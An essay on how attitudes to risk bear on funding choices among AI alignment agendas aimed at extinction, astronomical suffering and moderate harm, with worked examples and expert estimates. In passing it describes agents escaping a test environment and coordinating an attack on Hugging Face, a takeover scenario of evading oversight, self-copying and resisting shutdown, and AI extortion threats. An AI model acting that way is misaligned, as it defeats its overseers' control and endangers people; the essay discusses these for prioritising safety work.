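# How attitudes toward risk should shape the choice among alignment research agendas

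## What is being chosen, and what it means to be averse to risk

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. Some researchers want to keep AI from causing human extinction. Others want to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, or to limit serious damage that civilisation could repair. An alignment research agenda is a programme of research aimed at one of these dangers. Money and time spent on one agenda cannot be spent on another.

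Funders choose which alignment research agendas to support, and researchers choose which to work on. For example, Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supports the nonprofit Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. A funder can divide a fixed sum among several agendas, but a researcher mostly can't divide a career that way, and may learn only after a decade whether the chosen agenda was a good one.

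Anyone choosing among alignment research agendas is comparing results that nobody can foresee. They need estimates of how likely and how good each result is, and a rule for combining those estimates into a ranking. The rule can matter as much as the estimates. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew modelled a charity that lowers the chance of human extinction. With the same estimates, the charity ranked above doing nothing by expected value but below it under a moderately risk-averse rule.

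### The three harms

Extinction risk here means the chance that humanity dies out because of AI. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, gives the standard case, in which an artificial general intelligence with the wrong goals wipes out humans.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* offers factory farming as a historical comparison. By 2020 that industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year, and even that falls short of the definition. A civilisation spread across many stars could meet it by running enormous numbers of digital minds to do its computing, if the minds suffered and nobody in charge cared. DiGiovanni notes that philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer at all.

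Moderate harm is serious damage from AI that civilisation can recover from. Redwood investigated a real case at the mild end, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month-long power grid outage caused by AI agents would be nearer the severe end.

These categories leave gaps. If an AI kept humans as pets, comfortable but permanently powerless, it would cause neither extinction nor immense suffering, yet humanity could never recover. Writers on the subject often use the wider term "existential risk" for anything that permanently and drastically reduces the potential of intelligent life from Earth. The term covers this scenario, extinction and most s-risks, so donors to a charity that promises to reduce existential risk can't tell from that promise which of these harms it is working on.

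Work on s-risks is also not just a more thorough version of ordinary alignment work. DiGiovanni argues that getting AI systems to do what humans intend is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing astronomical suffering. It might not be sufficient because a sadist could use a perfectly obedient system to cause such suffering.

### Expected value and the birdwatcher

Each possible outcome of an option has a probability, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is, and a value, which is a number for how good it is. Decision theorists call this value utility. An option's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value.

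Pettigrew tests the rule on a birdwatcher named Sheila, who is choosing between two sites for a birthday trip. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She cares only about pleasure, and every new species gives her the same amount. At one unit of value per species, Shapwick Heath has an expected value of 49 and Leighton Moss has 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so by the standard rule she should go to Leighton Moss.

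Pettigrew thinks it rational for her to take the sure 49 instead. She gives up one species on average and in return rules out a birthday with no new birds. That is a small loss, and many people would accept a larger one. Someone whose aversion to risk Pettigrew still counts as moderate would take about 35 certain species over the same gamble.

The example depends on the stipulation that every species brings Sheila equal pleasure. If her pleasure grew only with the square root of the number of species, 49 species would be worth 7 units to her and 100 would be worth 10, so the gamble would be worth 5 on average. She would then go to Shapwick Heath under the standard rule, and we would need no other rule to explain her choice. Equal pleasure per species rules out that explanation, so if her caution is still reasonable, the reason must lie in how she treats uncertainty.

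### Four attitudes under one name

People use "risk aversion" for at least four different things, and a funder may hold any of them without the others.

One is the diminishing value of money or other goods. Each further unit adds less value than the last, so a moderate amount for certain is better than a gamble between a lot and nothing. Tomasik (2013) gives the example of personal wealth, where securing one's basic needs matters more than a long-shot bet on a second mansion. The square-root version of Sheila is another example, and expected value accounts for it without any change.

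Another kind of risk aversion gives bad outcomes extra weight after measuring how good or bad each outcome is. The original Sheila is an example, because she likes every bird equally and still plays it safe. The best-developed theory of this attitude is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which adjusts the weight of an outcome according to its rank from worst to best.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of acting on uncertain probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* gives the example of an option with an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of killing 1,800, where both estimates are shaky. If the estimates are right, the option saves 18 lives on average (36 minus 18). If each is one percentage point too optimistic, it loses 12. Many estimates in alignment research are similarly shaky. *Epistemic Norms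 for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that data on how advanced AI behaves are so scant that ignorance becomes a key variable in its own right.

Difference-making risk aversion is a dislike of the chance that one's own effort achieves nothing or does harm. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe a donor, Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give to two health charities. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If he gives everything to the charity with the higher expected value, he runs a 50% risk of achieving nothing. Splitting the money reduces that risk to perhaps 25%, so he splits it, even though this lowers the expected value of his donation.

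Giving extra weight to bad outcomes is easy to confuse with disliking wasted effort, but the two can lead to opposite choices. A slightly tightened version of another Rethink Priorities example shows how. Option A has a 99% chance of saving ten people, and option B has a 1% chance of saving 900. On average A saves 9.9 lives and B saves 9, but Rethink Priorities suggests that someone especially concerned to avoid the worst might still prefer B. That depends on what the 1% represents. Suppose it is the chance of a disaster that would kill the 900, and B would prevent that disaster. Then only ten people die under B, while A leaves a 1% chance that 900 or more die. Someone who puts enough weight on the worst outcome chooses B, while someone who hates wasted effort chooses A, because there is a 99% chance that the disaster would not have happened anyway. If instead the 900 are already in danger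 and B is a rescue attempt with a 1% chance of success, both attitudes favour A, because B makes the worst outcome nearly certain.

Work against extinction often looks like the first version. Greaves and colleagues report anecdotally that many donors prefer funding poverty relief to funding work against extinction, and give risk aversion as the reason. In their example, a donor named Evie has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance that her $1,000 decides whether humanity survives. Her reluctance makes sense if she is averse to achieving nothing. It makes much less sense if she is averse to the world going badly, because that attitude might well strengthen the case for guarding against catastrophe. Greaves and colleagues add that, in general, aversion to the world going badly can strengthen or weaken that case. For alignment agendas, the direction depends heavily on how bad the futures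 in which humanity survives might be.

### Why diminishing value does not settle the matter

Diminishing value is the most familiar and least controversial of the four attitudes. It also gives an impartial donor the least reason for caution. A second mansion adds little to its owner's life, but the tenth animal spared from suffering benefits as much as the first, however the donor feels about it. Tomasik makes this point in similar terms.

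Each extra dollar the donor gives might still do less good than the last, but this hardly matters for small sums. Paul Christiano's first reaction in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* is that twice the money does twice the good, because any one altruist's funds are tiny compared with those of all the world's philanthropists. If so, a small donor's impact is nearly proportional to the amount given, and the square-root argument for playing safe doesn't apply.

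The value of money is not always proportional to the amount. Tomasik thinks that the first money a start-up charity receives can be worth far more than later money, because it determines whether the project starts. Very large sums are also hard to spend well. Tomasik guesses that $1 billion is worth at most about 300 to 500 times as much as $1 million, rather than 1,000 times as much. Both effects probably apply to some degree to a grant of $36 million in a young field with few organisations.

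*Against much financial risk tolerance* argues for a third exception, which applies even to small donors. Being a small donor justifies taking more risk only if the other donors' gains and losses are independent of one's own. When all the funders of a cause get richer together, each extra dollar does less good, and when they all lose money together, it does more. Tomasik illustrates this with a charity that prevents one unit of suffering per dollar up to a budget of $100 million and 0.9 units per dollar beyond that. At $110 million, a donor's extra dollar prevents 0.9 units. If a market crash cuts the budget to $90 million, it prevents a full unit. One critic in the comments under the piece objected that stock markets have little to do with the opportunities for giving in poor countries, which may be right about malaria nets.

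It is less comforting for AI safety, where much of the money comes from AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that several of the main funders are heavily exposed to AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

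Diminishing returns affect how a funder should invest money before giving it away and, for large sums, how finely to divide it. They have very little bearing on whether a given million does more good against extinction or against astronomical suffering. Two funders can agree completely about diminishing returns and still disagree about that choice because they differ in one of three other attitudes: giving the worst futures extra weight, distrusting the probabilities, or being unwilling to accept a 99% chance of having spent the money for nothing.

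### Risk attitudes and value judgements

Someone may put s-risks first because they think suffering matters more than happiness, without being averse to risk. This is a view about what is good, and it would apply even if nothing were uncertain. Pettigrew distinguishes between ends and means. A theory of value specifies what to aim at, and a decision rule specifies how to pursue it when results are uncertain.

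Giving suffering extra weight and being averse to risk can lead to the same choice. Suppose two donors, Nora and Tom, are considering a project with an even chance of adding either 100 units of happiness or 60 units of suffering to the world. Nora believes a unit of suffering is twice as bad as a unit of happiness is good. She uses plain expected value, gets 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = −10, and declines to fund it. Tom counts the units equally, but he gives the worse outcome of any even gamble a weight of two-thirds. He gets 1/3 × 100 − 2/3 × 60, or about −7, and also declines.

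One way to tell them apart is to remove the uncertainty. If a project is certain to add both the 100 units of happiness and the 60 units of suffering, Nora still declines, at −20, but Tom now accepts, at +40. Another way is to remove the suffering and send them birdwatching in Sheila's place. Nora goes to Leighton Moss for her expected 50 species, while Tom goes to Shapwick Heath because the Leighton Moss gamble is worth only about 33 to him.

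Nora's view has a substantial literature behind it. DiGiovanni surveys suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give reducing suffering much higher priority than other goals. In the stricter versions, no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. A funder who holds such a view can strictly maximize expected value and still put s-risks first. Values can also shift priorities the other way. Pettigrew considers adding value to the best futures for their art and science, beyond the pleasure people take in them, and finds that enough of it can lead even a risk-averse donor to favor preventing extinction again, with no change in the donor's decision rule.

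Funders have a practical reason to keep the two apart, because it is easy to count the same worry twice. A funder who has already doubled the badness of suffering, and then gives s-risk outcomes extra weight because they are so terrible, should check whether the second adjustment reflects anything the first left out. The two are also open to different objections. Proof that a decision rule leads to inconsistent choices would be a problem for Tom but would not affect Nora's position.

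### The order of the decision

The decision is easier to make in stages. A funder first estimates how much each agenda raises or lowers the probability of each outcome, including whether it could backfire by increasing the risk it was meant to reduce or another serious risk. The funder also assigns values to the outcomes at this stage, before applying any decision rule. Next, the funder ranks the agendas under expected value and under each of the cautious rules, and checks whether the order changes. The funder then uses the ranking to set a budget, or a researcher uses it to choose a job, again taking diminishing returns into account. Doubt about which rule is right can wait until last, because a funder doesn't need to resolve it if the same agenda ranks first under every rule.

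## Describing how each research agenda changes the possible outcomes

To describe what an agenda does, a funder makes two forecasts, one with the grant and one without it. Each forecast lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The probabilities in each forecast add up to 1, so a grant that makes extinction one percentage point less likely must make other outcomes one point more likely in total. The value of the grant depends heavily on which outcomes become more likely, but funders can easily forget to ask this.

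The funder also needs to estimate the chance that the work changes nothing, because it fails, comes too late, or would have been done anyway by someone else. Tobias Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* gives a reason to take the last possibility seriously. Baumann argues that economic forces will push companies towards alignment, because a powerful AI system that doesn't reliably do what its owner wants is of little commercial use. He sees no similar incentive to guard against astronomical suffering.

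Listing a project's possible effects and their probabilities before averaging them is useful because projects with the same average effect can differ in ways that matter to donors. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point on average. That could be a certain reduction of 1 point. It could also be a 20% chance of a 5-point reduction and an 80% chance of no change. Or it could be a 60% chance of a 2-point reduction, a 20% chance of a 1-point increase, and a 20% chance of no change. The overall probability of extinction is the same in all three cases, but a donor who hates wasted effort, or who worries about doing harm, will not see them as equally good.

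Agendas can also fail together. Baumann suggests that the main difficulty in AI safety may be getting any reliable guarantee about how advanced AI will behave. Technical work against extinction and technical work against s-risks would both suffer if nobody could get such a guarantee, or if the AI systems that end up mattering work differently from the ones researchers can study now. The more agendas share such points of failure, the less protection a donor gets from dividing money between them. Splitting his gift between two charities made Mustafa less likely to achieve nothing only because the charities would succeed or fail independently, rather than both depending on the same fact.

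### Work against extinction

Most technical work on reducing extinction risk tries to prevent egregious misalignment, in which a very capable AI system pursues goals that its makers never intended and would be horrified by. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes a scenario in which such a system evades oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown, and then cripples infrastructure or develops biological or chemical weapons. Researchers are working on several of these steps. Some look inside a model for signs of deception. Others use a trusted model to monitor a more capable one, or test whether a system behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is checking.

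A research agenda that succeeds makes extinction less likely, and how it does so determines which other outcomes become more likely. If the research persuades governments to stop building dangerous systems, life continues much as it does now. If it makes the systems obedient, the outcome depends largely on who gives the orders and what they value. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) argues that aligning powerful AI with society's current values could make its current moral failings permanent. Its examples include factory farming on a larger scale and digital minds that suffer as a by-product of some other goal.

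The chance that a research agenda has no effect depends partly on timing. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. If Christiano is right, an agenda that needs ten years to produce results will probably be too late. A method that engineers can use next year has a better chance of helping, even if it is cruder.

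Work to prevent extinction can also backfire. Techniques that make AI more obedient also make it more useful, so companies may deploy it sooner and more widely. Another possible backfire, the near miss, especially worries s-risk researchers.

### Work against astronomical suffering

DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by their cause. In incidental s-risks, suffering is a by-product, as when a civilisation runs detailed simulations of evolution without caring about the simulated animals. In agential s-risks, someone causes the suffering on purpose. Natural s-risks arise without anyone acting, much like the suffering of wild animals on Earth.

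Baumann uses the term "worst-case AI safety" for technical work on building AI systems that reliably avoid s-risks, whatever else they do. Ordinary alignment research has the broader aim of building systems that reliably pursue human values. Baumann thinks avoiding s-risks may be somewhat easier, because ruling out particular bad outcomes is less ambitious than capturing everything people care about.

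Research on fail-safe measures is supposed to limit the damage if alignment fails. With a successful fail-safe, a misaligned AI might still take over, but without creating vast amounts of suffering. Baumann calls such a failure "benign", even though it could include the death of everyone. A fail-safe that makes astronomical suffering less likely may therefore make extinction more likely, and a funder who assumes that it makes a decent future more likely instead will overrate it.

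Another branch deals with conflict between AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation focused on s-risks, works on this problem. Suppose two powerful AI systems want the same resources, and one of them cares about human welfare. The other could threaten to create millions of suffering minds unless it gets its way. If the first refuses and the second carries out the threat, the result could be an s-risk that neither system wanted for its own sake. Baumann divides the problem into two tasks: giving other agents no reason to threaten an AI this way, and making sure the AI doesn't make or carry out such threats itself.

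Surrogate goals are a proposed solution to the first task. Designers would give an AI an extra goal about something harmless, such as a strong dislike of a particular useless metal object. An extortionist could then get just as much leverage by threatening to manufacture the objects, and if bargaining broke down, carrying out the threat would produce a lot of metal objects instead of a lot of suffering. This only works if the AI really does care about the objects and the extortionist believes it. DiGiovanni also lists AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict, some kinds of decision theory, and better coordination and security in AI laboratories.

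Work to reduce s-risks probably has a high chance of having no effect. The suffering would happen far in the future, in a world that is hard to picture, so it is difficult to know whether any present action would make that world better or worse. Philosophers call this difficulty cluelessness. DiGiovanni's answer is to focus on persistent states, conditions that last a very long time once the world enters them. If the first AI that can defend its goals against all rivals will determine the course of the future, researchers need to forecast events only up to that point. They still have to work out which persistent states are prone to s-risks, which DiGiovanni concedes may be very hard.

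People in the field also disagree about which measures are any good. One commenter under Baumann's piece had earlier proposed a set of suffering-focused safety measures, and now considers most of them inapplicable and clumsy. They dislike many of Baumann's ideas for similar reasons, but still favour research on bargaining, threats and surrogate goals. A funder would do better to estimate the effect of each project than to make a single estimate for the whole agenda.

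### Near misses

A near miss is an AI system that is almost aligned with human values, but whose remaining flaw makes the future worse than complete failure would have. An AI indifferent to people might kill them all for the resources they use, which would end their suffering. If designers instead taught a system that human lives must continue but failed to teach it that pain is bad, it might keep enormous numbers of people alive in misery.

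If near misses are likely, work to prevent extinction could increase s-risk. The commenter who favours research on bargaining argues that the worst failures come from alignment that works in some respects and not in others, and so wouldn't arise if nobody had tried to align AI. Another participant replied that a completely misaligned AI is dangerous too, because it might create suffering minds as a by-product or fight other AI systems that are aligned. The same participant added that plenty of people will work on alignment whatever any one funder does, so the funder needs to know whether *additional* work makes near misses more likely. It might make them less likely, by correcting the last flaw in a system that others were going to build anyway.

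Neither participant offers a probability, and it's hard to see how anyone could estimate one. Probably the best a funder can do is pick a range for the share of averted extinctions that would become near misses, and check whether the choice of agenda changes within that range. The share is also likely to differ between projects. Teaching an AI the whole of human values seems more likely to end in a near miss than detecting that a system is deceptive and switching it off, because switching it off doesn't leave an AI with partly learned values in control.

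### Work against moderate harm

The third kind of agenda covers AI mistakes, misuse, and harm to users. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines many of these risks. Misuse includes fraud, cyberattacks, and weapons development. Harm to users includes overreliance, which means trusting an AI system too much or becoming emotionally dependent on it. Researchers on this agenda test whether models give false information, build filters against dangerous requests, or study how people behave after months with an AI companion.

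The great advantage of moderate harm is that people can observe it and learn from it. In the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents left extensive records. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, describes how the agents coordinated to escape their test environment and exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Scribner also links to a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

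Investigators can use records of an attack by AI agents to work out how long it went unnoticed and what the repairs cost. Engineers can change a safeguard, run similar agents again and count how many misbehave. Nobody can run such tests on extinction or astronomical suffering, so estimates of what agendas aimed at preventing them achieve rest mostly on argument.

The MIT study asked 272 experts to estimate how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause a catastrophe. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. A harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion of damage, or led to the collapse of democratic norms. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no further measures against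 them. Scribner's chart of the results shows 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons.

The threshold for those percentages is much lower than extinction, which is why they look alarming next to common estimates of extinction risk. A single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. Civilisation would recover from most of the events that meet the definition, so the percentages are mainly evidence about moderate harm.

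The experts also estimated the risks again, assuming that organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective measures. Five of the 24 risks then stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power, and all 24 stayed above 5%. A profile requires paired estimates like these, with and without a measure. But these pairs describe broad efforts by governments and companies, and a research grant would account for only a small part of the difference between the two estimates.

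How much a risk worries experts is a poor substitute for such estimates. The full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also reports a survey of all the experts on which three risks concerned them most. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth on that list, but only 20th of 24 when experts on each risk rated its severity. The difference may arise because some topics are prominent in the news, or because the severity scale misses some harms.

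Research on reducing moderate harms can also backfire. If a medical AI makes one error in a thousand cases instead of one in fifty, doctors will probably stop checking its answers, and the remaining errors will reach patients. Total harm may still fall, but by less than the error rate.

### One technique, several aims

The three agendas share many tools. A monitor that catches an AI system trying to sabotage its developer's computers prevents an expensive incident this year, and a better version might prevent a takeover later. The Hugging Face agents did only moderate harm, but they escaped a test environment and coordinated without permission. Scribner lists evading oversight and gaining access to real-world systems among the abilities a rogue AI would need. A project that studies those agents could reasonably count as work on preventing either incidents or takeovers.

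People disagree about how far this extends to s-risks. Baumann writes that it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment work were also the most effective way to reduce them. A commenter compares this to calling it a striking coincidence that one search algorithm can answer two unrelated queries, which search engines routinely do. The comparison shows that a general technique can serve aims its inventors never thought of, but not that the people applying it will choose those aims. Someone in the same discussion conceded that researchers could in principle align an AI with the goal of reducing s-risks, but expected them in practice to align it with human values or some economic goal.

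Baumann expects few strong trade-offs between the two kinds of work when engineers design AI systems from scratch. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, recommend looking for projects that reduce one of the two risks without increasing the other, or that reduce both. People with very different values could agree to fund such projects.

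Even when nothing backfires, a project that prevents extinction also raises the chance of astronomical suffering. If humanity survives, it might spread across the galaxy and treat its digital minds well, or it might treat them terribly. How much the project adds to the chance of each outcome depends on what surviving futures are like. A funder who thinks almost all of them are good can nearly ignore the added risk of suffering.

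### How likely the harms are

The best-known figure for extinction comes from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 respondents. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high numbers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions another round in 2024 with results to come, but Kauk's comparison from November 2026 still uses the 2023 answers.

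How much worry people report in a survey depends on how the question is worded and who answers it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's complaint that the framing of the AI Impacts survey encourages answers about extinction. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, what worried them most about AI, and concluded in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that on the whole the researchers weren't concerned about an existential threat. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still name disinformation as the biggest worry.

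Who answers a survey can affect the result even more. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their average answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference from the 2023 result to who chose to attend. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

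Kauk asked 241 AI language models the 2023 question in November 2026. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, which is a reason for funders not to count them as 241 extra experts. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and it isn't clear why.

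Individual experts' estimates vary more widely than the models' estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several recent statements. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Scribner also cites Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, says that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

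These figures can't simply be averaged, because they cover different periods and events. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others to mean a loss of control. Someone who expects AI to rule over a surviving humanity would give a high answer to the 2023 question and a low one to a question about extinction alone. A future of permanent, AI-run misery could also count as disempowerment under the 2023 question, so a funder who enters the whole answer as extinction and then adds a separate figure for s-risks would count that future twice.

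There is much less evidence about how likely s-risks are. None of these surveys asked separately about astronomical suffering. Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, while DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely. These are judgements by people who have thought about the subject at length, but none of them gave a percentage.

Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. Sotala and Gloor's broadest category covers cases where a small fraction of a huge population suffers and the total exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history, even if nearly everyone else is happy. DiGiovanni's comparison concerns only the worst cases, which are rarer. Anyone who quotes a probability of s-risk should say which kind they mean, because the two probabilities could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

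A funder most needs to know how much a project would reduce a risk, and even a perfect estimate of the risk doesn't include that. If the chance of extinction is 10%, a million dollars of research might reduce it to 9% or only to 9.9999%. The funder has to go back to the profile of the particular project and guess the size of the reduction.

### The running example

The rest of the comparison uses a simple example with four possible outcomes and three agendas that cost the same. The figures are fictional and serve only to show how the decision rules work.

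Agenda A targets extinction, moving 1 percentage point of probability from it to the other three outcomes in proportion to their current probabilities. Agenda B targets s-risk, moving 0.1 percentage points from astronomical suffering to the mediocre future. Agenda C targets moderate harm, raising the value of the mediocre future from 40 to 41 without changing any probabilities.

| Outcome | Value | No grant | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
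|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | +100 | 40% | 40.444% | 40% | 40% |
| Mediocre future | +40 | 49% | 49.544% | 49.1% | 49%, value now +41 |
| Extinction | 0 | 10% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Astronomical suffering | −500 | 1% | 1.011% | 0.9% | 1% |

Agendas A and B each reduce the probability of the outcome they target by a tenth. A's reduction is ten times larger in percentage points only because extinction starts out ten times as likely as B's target. Agenda C prevents some moderate harm, which by definition doesn't end civilisation, so it makes the mediocre future somewhat better.

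The value of −500 makes astronomical suffering five times as bad as flourishing is good, which is partly a moral judgement. Sotala and Gloor point out that classical utilitarians may consider miserable lives exactly as bad as the same number of happy lives is good. A classical utilitarian could still accept −500 by assuming that the bad future contains more minds or more intense experiences. The bottom row is for futures that are terrible on balance, so a future with many happy people and some astronomical suffering could belong in the mediocre row if its total value were about 40.

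A divides the point it moves among the three outcomes with survivors, in proportion to their probabilities. These outcomes have a combined probability of 90%, and astronomical suffering, the bottom row, makes up one-ninetieth of that. A therefore raises the probability of astronomical suffering by one-ninetieth of a point, or about 0.011 points, which is one-ninth of the probability that B removes.

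The rule of proportion assumes that a world saved from extinction resembles the average world that was never in danger, but a world that narrowly escaped may be different. If a tenth of the saved probability went to astronomical suffering, A would add 0.1 points to the bottom row, the same amount that B removes. The share could also be smaller than one-ninetieth, because a civilisation that had just come close to destroying itself might be unusually careful afterwards.

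### Mistakes in the description

A funder can go wrong at this stage by leaving out outcomes worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor observed in 2017 that earlier writing about superintelligent AI had mostly treated extinction as the worst case. Without the bottom row of the table, B would have nothing to reduce, and A would only replace a zero with something positive. Any probability entered in that row is a guess, but omitting the row has the same effect as entering zero, which is probably a worse guess.

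Another mistake is to assume that nothing will backfire. The table shows B reducing astronomical suffering by 0.1 points, but that could be the average for a project with a 75% chance of reducing the risk by 0.2 points and a 25% chance of raising it by 0.2. If the chances were even, the average benefit would be zero, and if they were reversed, B would be worse than no grant. DiGiovanni suggests that narrowly targeted work on s-risks may be less likely to backfire than broad work, because it changes fewer things by accident. It helps to ask the people proposing a project how it would be most likely to do harm, though they may have no answer only because they haven't looked for one.

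A project's label can also mislead. DiGiovanni lists security and coordination in AI laboratories among ways to reduce s-risks, but keeping a dangerous model from being stolen might do more to reduce extinction risk, or ordinary cybercrime, than s-risks. A funder who labels such a project B and records a change only in the bottom row will miss most of its effects. Filling in every row for every project before labeling it avoids this.

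## Ranking agendas by expected value

To rank agendas by expected value, a funder multiplies the change in each outcome's probability by that outcome's value and adds up the results. Agenda C changes a value instead of a probability, so there the funder multiplies the change in value by the probability. Without a grant, the world of the running example has an expected value of 40 + 19.6 + 0 − 5 = 54.6. The agendas add these amounts to it:

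| Outcome | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | +0.444 | 0 | 0 |
| Mediocre future | +0.218 | +0.040 | +0.490 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Astronomical suffering | −0.056 | +0.500 | 0 |
| Total gain | 0.607 | 0.540 | 0.490 |

Agenda A has the highest expected value gain, at about 0.607. It moves one percentage point of probability from extinction, valued at 0, to the surviving futures, valued at about 60.7 on average. Nearly all of Agenda B's gain comes from preventing suffering.

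### How easily the order changes

A leads B by only 0.067 units when astronomical suffering is valued at −500. If the value is below −560, B comes first, and at −1,000 B gains 1.04 units while A gains only 0.55. A funder who lowers the value in this way thinks the bad future is worse, but hasn't become averse to risk. If the value is above −450, B drops behind C.

The ranking is even more sensitive to near misses. In the example, about 1.1% of the averted extinctions end in astronomical suffering. If that share were above 2.3%, B would rank above A, and above 12%, A would do more harm than good. A would also lose its lead if it lowered extinction risk by less than 0.89 points, rather than the full point in the example, and nobody can estimate a research programme's effect that accurately.

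Moral views can also change the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the possibility that people have a duty not to create bad lives but no duty to create good ones. For a funder who believes this, A loses most of its gain but is still worth something because it protects people already alive, while B keeps almost all of its gain.

### Why maximise expected value

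The most familiar argument for the rule is that, over a long enough series of independent choices, someone who maximises expected value will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who follows any given alternative (Tarsney 2018, *Exceeding Expectations*). But the series may have to be very long. If Sheila the birdwatcher chose the gamble on 100 trips, she would have only a 54% chance of seeing more species than on 100 safe trips. Over 10,000 trips, the chance would be about 98%.

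Humanity can go extinct only once, so a funder can't count on results averaging out over many attempts. A funder with a thousand Earths could back agenda A on all of them and expect to save about ten. With one Earth, there is a 99% chance that A makes no difference to whether humanity dies out, and no later success could make up for extinction. A funder's grants also aren't independent, since the success of most of them depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

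Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, agrees that the usual arguments don't favour expected value over risk-averse rules, and offers a new argument for expected value. Each decision belongs to a larger series, and all but the most risk-averse people would want every choice in the series to maximise expected value. This is a good reason to ignore risk for a donor who makes many moderate, unrelated gifts, but a weaker one for someone whose whole series of choices depends on one event.

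Another argument starts from the sure-thing principle. Suppose two projects would both achieve nothing if future AI systems worked very differently from today's. Under the principle, a funder should ignore that case and compare the projects only where their results differ. Together with a few other conditions, the closely related independence condition implies that a person's choices maximise the expectation of *some* utility function. Lara Buchak rejects the sure-thing principle because it rules out caring about how risky an option is as a whole.

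Someone can accept the principle without being risk neutral. The theorem doesn't determine which utility function to use, so a donor could choose one on which saving 1,000 lives is worth less than 1,000 times as much as saving one. Tarsney distinguishes two views of these values. On the first, ethics supplies them and a rational agent maximises their expectation. On the second, they only represent how the agent already ranks uncertain prospects. The running example assumes the first view, but the theorem supports only the second.

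Defenders of expected value also use money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave a person worse off for certain. Someone who violates independence may plan to take a gamble if a coin lands tails, and then prefer something safer once it has. A trader could charge a small fee for each change of plan. Grant-makers rarely face such trades, but a foundation that moves its staff from agenda A to agenda B in spring and back again in autumn suffers a similar loss. A person who foresees the change of mind can avoid the loss by sticking to the original plan or refusing the first trade.

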